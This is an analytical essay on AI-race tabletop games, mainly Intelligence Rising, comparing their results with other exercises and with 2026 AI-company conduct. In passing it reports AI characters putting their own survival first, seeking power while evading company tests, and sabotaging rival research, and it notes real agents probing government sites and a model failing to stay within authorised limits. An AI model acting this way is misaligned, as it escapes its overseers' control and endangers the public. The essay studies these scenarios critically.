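| Behaviour | Wording | Games it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race to advance their technology | "almost always" | Games in which all research is public |
| At least one team champions AI safety | "almost every game" | All games, though the team may be a government |
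| Most teams use underhand tactics in private | "most games" | All games |
| States compete through companies they support | "most games" | All games |
| American companies agree to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources | "quite a few games" | All games |
| The side in second place attacks the leader | "quite a few games" | All games |
| Companies use their actions to recruit or poach researchers | "often" | Unclear |
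| More than one team develops RTAI on the final turn | "often" | Unclear |
| Companies cut corners on safety in the endgame | "frequently" | Unclear |
| A team breaks an agreement to slow down or develop RTAI jointly | "common" | The "few games" with such an agreement |
| A team delays deployment over imminent safety concerns | "no team" | Games in which a team is ready to deploy |

"Most games" should mean at least 22 of the 43. The other phrases are harder to turn into numbers. One reader might take "quite a few" to mean eight games and another 20, and the three facilitators may not have agreed on its meaning either.

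The claim that companies almost always race applies only to games where all research is public, and the number of such games isn't reported. If there were ten and companies raced in nine, the claim would be true but wouldn't cover the other 33 games. Secret research was common enough that games with entirely public research may have been a minority.

"Often" could also refer to turns instead of games. If a few company teams poached staff every turn, a facilitator could conclude that companies often poach, even if most teams never tried it.

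Late safety work is one of the most worrying patterns, but its frequency is especially unclear. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no frequency for it in their table of trends. In the discussion that follows, they say companies "frequently" cut corners, which could mean a third of games or nearly all of them.

The forms could have provided some numbers, but neither the preprint nor the *Futures* article gives counts for the eleven themes. Counts from even 17 forms would have helped. Suppose competition for researchers was ranked as a strong theme on 14 of them. If the 17 games were a random sample of many similar games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 57 to 96 per cent. Though wide, that range would support the claim that such competition features in most games.

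The forms might have been less useful on safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues name only four of the eleven themes, and none of the four is about companies putting off safety work.

Combining four years of games could also hide changes over time. Of the 43 games, 27 took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16 after it. The facilitators noticed that players' early worries about privacy and disinformation were especially common before the release. They also give a figure for invasions of Taiwan only for "the most recent games". They don't say whether company teams raced as hard after the release as before it, although they had the dates needed to compare the two periods.

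### The preprint's summary and its detailed table

The preprint's executive summary and detailed table differ somewhat on how common these behaviours were. In the summary, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that a race "generally emerges" between companies, and they apply this to all the games. In the table, they write that this "almost always" happens, but only when all research is public.

The claim about attacks is stronger in the summary than in the table. According to the summary, races often lead to a split between national blocs, in which the loser uses military action to stop the winner from deploying RTAI. According to the table, the side in second place attacks in "quite a few games", and the example given is a cyber operation.

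The summary also describes deception as common even when teams have agreed to slow down and focus on safety. But according to the table, only a few games had an agreement to slow down or develop RTAI jointly, so even if teams often broke these agreements, that might mean only three or four cases in four years. The summary also mentions that tension over autonomous weapons was followed by agreements between companies and the US government, but it leaves out the companies that refused.

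The summary makes military attacks and broken agreements sound more regular than the table supports, though it does not exaggerate consistently. The table, which remains in the *Futures* article, is the better guide to the observed behavior.

### What it means that no team delayed

The report that no team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns is the only one in the list with an exact number of cases. So if two assumptions hold, we can use it to estimate how rare such delays are.

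If a team has the same probability *p* of delaying for this reason in every game, and games are independent, the chance of seeing no such delays in *n* games is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Independent games that reached the decision | 95% upper limit on the chance of a delay |
|---|---|
| 43 | 7% |
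| 30 | 10% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 10 | 26% |

The 7 per cent limit holds only if all 43 games reached the decision. Counting only the games with a completed form leaves at most 17 games and raises the limit to 16 per cent.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many games reached deployment. Some games ended earlier, though not often, because a team gained a decisive advantage in cyber power. Others could have ended when global stability collapsed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team a delay "in almost all games". If this means almost all of the 43 games, the limit stays close to 7 per cent. If it means almost all of the games in which a team was ready to deploy, the number of games could be much smaller.

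Several teams often reached RTAI in the same game, so there may have been more decisions than games. But a company is less likely to wait if its rival is about to deploy, so counting each company's decision as independent evidence would make the result look more certain than it is.

The games were not fully independent either. The facilitators shared lessons between sessions and ran ten of the games together. Some sessions took place on consecutive days, including two conference games that Gruetzemacher and Fox ran in Sweden in April 2023 and two think-tank games that Gruetzemacher ran in the United States that July. If one facilitator tended to present the offer of a delay in a way that discouraged players from accepting it, all of his games would probably end the same way.

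Survey researchers have a standard correction for this problem, which is to divide the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of observations in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If the 43 games form three clusters of about 14, one for each facilitator, and the correlation is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 18 independent games. The upper limit would then be about 15 per cent. The correlation of 0.1 is invented, since nobody has measured it, but the calculation shows that even a weak influence from the facilitators could double the limit.

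The facilitators may also have forgotten a delay. If they forgot one, the limit for 43 independent games would rise from about 7 to about 11 per cent. But a delay would be hard to forget, because it would come at the climax of the game, in response to a question the facilitator had just asked, and all three facilitators care about AI safety. Their memory of whether a delay happened is probably more reliable than their memory of how often companies poached staff.

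Even ten independent games without a delay would be good evidence that the rate is not much above a quarter. It is therefore reasonable to believe that teams in these games rarely delayed over safety, though the evidence does not support a limit as precise as 7 per cent. A team that waited for another reason, such as a promise to an ally, might not count as having delayed over safety.

### Excluded and later games

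The analysis leaves out all games that used the policy tree, which the designers added in 2023 to cover AI regulation. The 43 remaining games are easier to compare because they use much the same rules. The designers did not switch completely to the new version, and 15 of the 43 games took place in 2023 or 2024.

The excluded games could have provided a useful test. Government players in the older version struggled to think of inventive regulation, and a policy tree might give them better ideas earlier. If companies in the excluded games still raced and put off safety work, it would be harder to blame these behaviours on a lack of policy ideas in government. If they were more cautious, the older rules would seem to have contributed more to these behaviours. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many games they excluded or how companies behaved in them.

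Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the game, ran more than 20 games between November 2022 and April 2024, according to its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). Only 14 of the 43 games in the analysis fall in that period, so at least six others are missing.

Some of the missing games may not have used the policy tree. The charity also ran a game spread over three sessions with an academic partner, and practice games in which new facilitators tried out other languages. It had at least eight facilitators by then, four of them still in training. The article covers only games run by the original three.

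If only six games are missing, delays over safety would be uncommon even if a team had delayed in all six, since that would be six games out of 49, or 12 per cent. But a single delay would show that players sometimes accept the offer.

Two of the charity's other sessions were what it calls "high-stakes" games, organised with an AI consultancy to bring together people from industry, government and civil society. These could be especially informative if the players included people who make decisions like those in the game in real life. The charity planned a third for July 2024 and hoped to publish something about the series by the end of the year.

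Technology Strategy Roleplay's 2024 trustees' report gives the number of games and clients but does not describe how company teams played. The methods CSER lists for evaluating the game include surveys before and after a session, observation during play and facilitators' assessments. Surveys may show whether players changed their minds about AI, but an observer's notes would be more useful for checking whether companies raced, particularly if the observer was not also running the game.

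The charity has stayed active since then, spending £220,105 in the year to April 2025, more than in the previous 18 months, according to its entry in an online directory of charities, *Technology Strategy Roleplay*. It has probably run more games, but neither the *Futures* article nor the charity's 2024 report shows whether the patterns held in them.

Racing had already appeared under the first tabletop rules, but there is no similar evidence for late safety work or the refusal to delay. Gruetzemacher and colleagues hope to publish lessons from the newer facilitators, whose sessions could show whether these behaviours also appear when somebody else runs the game. The comparison would be most convincing if the new facilitators read the original list of behaviours only after recording what the companies did.

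## Whether other exercises and real companies show the same behaviour

New facilitators would still be running Intelligence Rising. A harder test is whether people who play AI developers in games with different rules also race, put off safety work, seek government support and sometimes cooperate. Few exercises allow this comparison, because in most of them nobody plays a developer or the organisers decide in advance what the developer does.

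### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The closest match to Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. The project has run the exercise more than 30 times. Each session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Some players therefore had inside knowledge of a leading AI developer, but the project doesn't say whether they played the companies.

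Players start in April 2027, partway through *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's fictional forecast of the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. In the story, an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The designers start here because they consider it the last part of their forecast that is anywhere near robust. They think governments are unlikely to intervene heavily before then, and no company is likely to have good enough security to keep China out.

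This starting point limits what the exercise can show about racing. An Alphabet team in Intelligence Rising has several turns in which it could choose not to race. In the AI Futures exercise, the race is already close at the start and any neglect of safety work before April 2027 is scripted, so the players choose only whether to carry on.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen people. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable every round at a pace set by the scenario. Adler, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, played the AI. He began by rolling dice for its values, which made it not malicious but willing to put its own survival before the good of humanity. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, nobody plays the AI, and a dice roll decides its safety only when a team deploys it.

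Most sessions of the AI Futures Project's exercise end with somebody building superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions escalate to a world war. The project also says that governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and leave power to the leading company. All of this resembles Intelligence Rising. But the project doesn't report how often companies cut corners on safety, asked a government for help or kept an agreement. The frequent arrival of superintelligence is also weak evidence of how companies choose to act, since the exercise begins only about nine months before its scenario expects superintelligence.

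The project has tried variants that are more informative about cooperation. By one player's account, the human side won easily in a session where the US government feared losing control of AI and led an international pause. In another, only the Chinese government was this cautious, and it had little to offer the United States or the leading American company in return for stopping. The AIs won. The companies in that session tested their systems mainly for flagrant misbehaviour and missed an AI that was seeking power more carefully. These outcomes fit the Intelligence Rising facilitators' view that cooperation usually depends on governments, but they come from only two sessions.

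In some sessions, the AI itself has slowed the race. In one, the AI characters refused to build more capable successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, the American AI stopped working on new capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage Chinese research. A company team in Intelligence Rising never has to negotiate with its own system, so it may find racing easier than a real developer would.

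### Adaptations and ready-made characters

Sentient Futures, an organisation that works on the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures exercise for the animal movement. It ran the original once to learn the mechanics, then ran two versions with a scenario about animals. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the second version, held in Warsaw in September 2025. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played for three hours, two to a role, as governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners and others. The organisers matched roles to players' expertise, but the players did not run AI companies themselves.

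AI companies were already speeding up their research when the story began in January 2029. After the second round, the players learned that American companies had built AGI. The United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed, and by the last round the two countries were close to war. The earlier session on animals had ended in much the same way. Pauses have also failed in Intelligence Rising, though Sentient Futures does not say who broke this one or whether an AI company was involved.

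In one episode, vegan employees at a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and the strike worked for a while. Once AGI could replace the strikers, the US government ordered the company to fire them. American company teams in Intelligence Rising usually keep much more control over their own affairs.

The organisers say that next time they would make players spend more actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. Even players who had come to discuss animals apparently found the race hard to ignore. A race may draw players' attention whatever a game is about, but the organisers had also included this one in the scenario they gave players.

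A newer version of the AI Futures exercise starts in January 2028 and splits the leading company into two roles, its leadership and its safety team, according to an event page from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. This could show whether a safety team can slow its own managers down, which is hard to see in Intelligence Rising, where two or three players divide the same research capacity. But someone would then argue for safety because their role required it, so the appearance of a safety champion would mean less.

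*No Man's Land*, a game kit from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, goes further in specifying the companies' motives. One character, Hester, runs a defence-focused AI company and is very good at selling to the government, but needs private money because AI development is expensive. A player in this role who asks the Pentagon for a contract is following the character description. The kit comes without results, so it can't confirm any of the four behaviours.

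That leaves two exercises with some results to compare, and one is an adaptation of the other.

| Exercise | Sessions | Who played AI companies | Racing | Putting off safety work | Seeking government support | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | More than 30 | Unclear, but players included staff of AI companies | Under way at the start | No overall result | No overall result | A successful pause in one variant |
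| Sentient Futures | 3, including one of the original exercise | Leaders of the animal movement in the Warsaw session | Under way at the start | No result | No result | A short pause that collapsed |

### Games in which players advise governments

RAND, an American research institute, has also run games about AGI, but most are about governments. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how AGI could change relations between states. The game concerns national leaders' decisions, so it may help show how a country would react if a rival were ahead, but it can't show whether the leading company would have slowed down.

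In RAND's Infinite Potential series, players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security during an AI crisis. RAND ran one scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of a second scenario. A third, about foreign influence and domestic unrest, was played in seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. No team played an AI company in any of these 17 sessions.

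In Two Moonshots, the script has a company ask for government support. As RAND's Richard Girven describes it, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, while an American company claims that it already has AGI and asks Washington for immediate help. The company would make this request in all six sessions even if every player thought that a real company would keep quiet, so the request doesn't show how players expect companies to behave.

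These games are better evidence about the government's side of such a bargain. Girven reports that players needed a way to verify the company's technical claims and a better system for working with AI developers. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* recommends that the government learn more about what developers are building and form partnerships with them before a crisis. Both support the Intelligence Rising facilitators' view that governments know less than companies and tend to start late.

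*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) also found that players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' advice also depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The rules of Intelligence Rising settle whether being first brings a lasting advantage, since a team wins by safely developing RTAI. If real executives disagree about how much the first company would gain, some of them may have less reason to hurry than a company team in the game does.

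RAND's record-keeping is also better. In the seven games on foreign influence, dedicated notetakers used a standard template, and the researchers compared the notes across sessions. The Intelligence Rising facilitators had forms for only 17 of their 43 games.

RAND has also begun to study business. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used published research, interviews and five exercises to examine how companies and civil society could reduce AI risks when governments act too slowly. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) describes a related scenario in which players took the roles of business and civil society leaders. These roles are closer to that of a company team, but a business leader need not run an AI developer. Asking what companies could usefully do also differs from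 observing what they do when a rival is about to overtake them.

### How independent the exercises are

The Sentient Futures exercise can't independently confirm the results of the AI Futures exercise, because it uses an adapted version of the same game. Its organisers also thank Eli Lifland and Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project for helping to develop and run it.

Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise are more independent of each other. Different teams made them, and none of the three Intelligence Rising facilitators is among the reviewers whom the AI Futures Project thanks by name, though some reviewers did not agree to be named. The rules also differ, most obviously because a person plays the AI in the AI Futures exercise. Both exercises produce cyberattacks, invasions of Taiwan and companies that outpace governments, so an odd rule in one of them is unlikely to fully explain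 these outcomes.

Both teams do start from similar beliefs, however. They expect AI to advance quickly, see the United States and China as the main rivals, and think that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project called for slowing research so that superintelligence arrives no earlier than 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The Intelligence Rising facilitators have also proposed treaties and stricter regulation. People can hold these views and still run a fair exercise, but a designer who doubted that a dangerous race existed would probably have built a different one.

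Both games make the race close without any action by the players, but they do it in different ways. *AI 2027* puts the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind it. In Intelligence Rising, a lead of that size disappears within a two-year turn.

Players share these beliefs. Adler, for example, called the global race to AGI a "very risky gamble" when he announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He later played the AI in a simulation of such a race. His experience at OpenAI made him a well-informed player, but it also meant he arrived with a firm opinion about what the real companies were doing.

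The AI Futures exercise is also partly circular. More than a dozen tabletop exercises, with hundreds of people, informed *AI 2027*, and the published exercise starts from that scenario. Suppose players in an early session had their company hurry, and the writers found this convincing and included it in the scenario. Later players would start with a company that was already hurrying, and many would have read how the story continues. If they hurried too, this would add little evidence beyond the early session.

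So it would be a mistake to count the 43 games and the other 30 or more as over 70 separate tests, because they use two designs with some shared origins. An exercise designed by people who run technology companies, or by researchers sceptical about AI races, would be more valuable than another 30 sessions of either design.

### Racing and safety promises at real companies

Real AI companies also have rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 within weeks of each other at the end of 2025, according to the *2025 Year in Review* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The timing looks like a race, but it could partly be luck. If three companies each released one model on a random day in a 13-week quarter, all three releases would fall within four weeks 23 per cent of the time. Close releases are also evidence only that the companies compete,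 as car makers do, and not that any of them did less safety work to release sooner.

At the start of the same year, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that IAPS describes as shaking up the whole conversation about AI. The game leaves newcomers like DeepSeek to the facilitator, so its race may be milder than the real one.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 more closely matches the reported behaviour. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company team in the endgame could likewise turn down a delay because it lacked such a lead.

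Anthropic's case differs from the game in two ways. Anthropic changed its promise in public, whereas the Microsoft team in the facilitators' clearest example signed a treaty and secretly broke it. Anthropic also gave up a promise to pause, which does not necessarily mean giving up safety work. The new policy, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on published plans for improving safety and on reports about the risks of its models. To compare Anthropic with a team that leaves its safety technologies until the last turn, we would need to know whether the change leads it to do more or less safety research.

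### Dealing with governments

Company teams in Intelligence Rising warn governments about safety and ask them for resources or favourable rules. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation of AI, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This matches the teams' safety warnings, but it is less clear that OpenAI was asking for favourable treatment, because binding rules would restrict OpenAI too. A large developer might still prefer one national set of rules that it has helped to shape, so we can't tell from the request whether OpenAI was acting in the public interest or its own. Facilitators of the game had the same difficulty judging the motives of safety champions.

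Twenty days later, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed what the White House called an accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

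The accord is a poor match for the bargains in the game because its listed terms are things that companies should do, with no visas, money or military protection in return. The companies may have gained something less tangible, such as the president's goodwill or less pressure for stricter laws, but the text of the agreement can't prove that they signed for that reason. The accord also falls well short of a public-private partnership, since the government takes no share in the companies and no part in deciding what they deploy.

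On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). If this body gained real powers over developers, the United States would move closer to a race in which states take direct control. A new office and a voluntary accord don't yet give the government that control.

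### Cooperation and pauses in September 2026

Real companies have also cooperated without a government order. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate as well. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), by the news agency ANI, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

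A reader of the list of recurring behaviours would not have expected the two companies to promise to let evaluators in. Players rarely made audits a priority, and the facilitators thought that cooperation usually needed a government to step in. But this promise is the least demanding part of Amodei's proposal. A company can let evaluators in and still release models as fast as before, while it could lose a lead by coordinating the pace of research. Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators also did not depend on anyone else, whereas the other two steps need rivals and governments to agree.

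The evaluator pledges and the accord were both less than a month old in early October, so it was too early to tell whether companies would keep them. What evaluators can see, and whether any company delays something because of their findings, will be better evidence than the promises.

OpenAI has made some more costly decisions. By 25 September, it had said that it would pause training and some uses of its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to summer incidents involving the company's AI agents. On 28 September, OpenAI was reported to be shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within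 its authorised limits in internal tests.

These cases fit the company teams least well. The facilitators had suggested that pausing before RTAI was perhaps unrealistic, but here a leading developer paused on its own while strong rivals kept working. The incidents may explain why. Avin and colleagues found that agreements on safety were easier to reach when players recognised a common threat, were already inclined to cooperate, or started cooperating early. Every developer can recognise the threat from an AI that gets out of its developer's control. In Intelligence Rising, the equivalent often comes only with the last roll of the dice, when it is too late for the players to change their minds.

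### Why shelving a model differs from giving up RTAI

OpenAI's decision does not contradict the report that no team in the game delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns, because OpenAI gave up much less than a team would have by delaying. It had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so its customers still had a recent model. It can also release GPT-6.1 Astra later or use what it learned in a successor. A company team that holds back RTAI in the final turn has no later turn in which to deploy it, so it gives up its chance of winning that way.

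The same company could sensibly delay in one situation and refuse in the other. As an invented example, suppose a new model would earn a company 4 points over the year, but has a 30 per cent chance of a serious failure, in which case the company earns nothing and loses 10 points. Releasing it now is worth −0.2 points on average. If the company waits three months, it earns only 3 points when things go well, but the chance of failure drops to 10 per cent. The average rises to 1.7, so a company that cares only about itself should wait.

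Suppose that the company has RTAI, that winning is worth 10 points and that every other ending is worth nothing. The system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe now and a 90 per cent chance after a delay, but there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival will finish first during the delay. Deploying now is worth 7 points on average and waiting is worth 3.6, so the company deploys now, even though the safety figures are the same as before.

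A real company also has to face its customers and regulators after a product fails. OpenAI had internal test results that gave it a specific fault to fix, while a company team in the game may know only which safety technologies it has completed.

Withholding a model from the public may not slow the race much either, because the developer can usually keep using it for research and build the next one sooner. OpenAI's pause in training affected work inside the company, so it is the better comparison with a team that stops before RTAI.

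The evidence in the game's favour needs the same caution. Anthropic removed a promise about what it would do in a future situation, but it has not yet had to choose between deploying RTAI and letting a competitor deploy it first. If shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was too small a sacrifice to count as evidence against the game, then a change in a policy document does not prove what Anthropic would do in the endgame either.

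### Why a match with company conduct proves little

People expected AI companies to race long before Intelligence Rising existed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013, four years before Avin's first role-play. In the model, teams compete to build the first advanced AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams can make disaster more likely. Less obviously, giving the teams more information about each other's capabilities can also make it more likely. This second result resembles the facilitators' report that races almost always develop when all research is public.

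An event that everyone already expects is weak evidence that a game is realistic. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the game captures real companies' incentives. A cluster of competing releases is 95 per cent likely if it does, and 90 per cent likely if it doesn't, because companies compete anyway. Seeing the releases should raise this person's confidence only to about 51 per cent. A more surprising event, with a 60 per cent chance if the game is right and 10 per cent if it is wrong, would raise it to about 86 per cent.

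Matches are also easy to find afterwards. If AI companies make 20 prominent decisions in a year, and each has a 10 per cent chance of resembling a given one of the four behaviours by accident, there is an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one example of that behaviour. If the behaviours are independent, there is a 60 per cent chance of finding examples of all four. A reader looking for careful companies in 2026 could compile an equally respectable list.

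Gruetzemacher and colleagues posted their preprint in October 2024, so they can't have shaped their list to fit what companies did in 2025 or 2026. That makes any match with those years somewhat stronger evidence. But they were describing what players had done, and they did not register a forecast of what real companies would do, with a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether it had come true. Green could mark his role-players' forecasts right or wrong, but a statement like "Companies often put off safety work" fits almost any year's news.

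An example of a testable forecast is "Before the end of 2026, no leading American developer will shelve the planned release of a new model because of safety tests." GPT-6.1 Astra would have counted against it. The facilitators never made that forecast, and they might reasonably have refused to, because the game is about RTAI, not ordinary products. For the same reason, the events of September 2026 can't prove them wrong.

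Future sessions could properly test whether players' decisions match those of real companies. Before an AI company's next major decision, facilitators could have several groups play it out and publish what each group decided. They should also ask some people who have never heard of the game to predict the decision, since general knowledge of how businesses behave may be enough to get most of the answers right.
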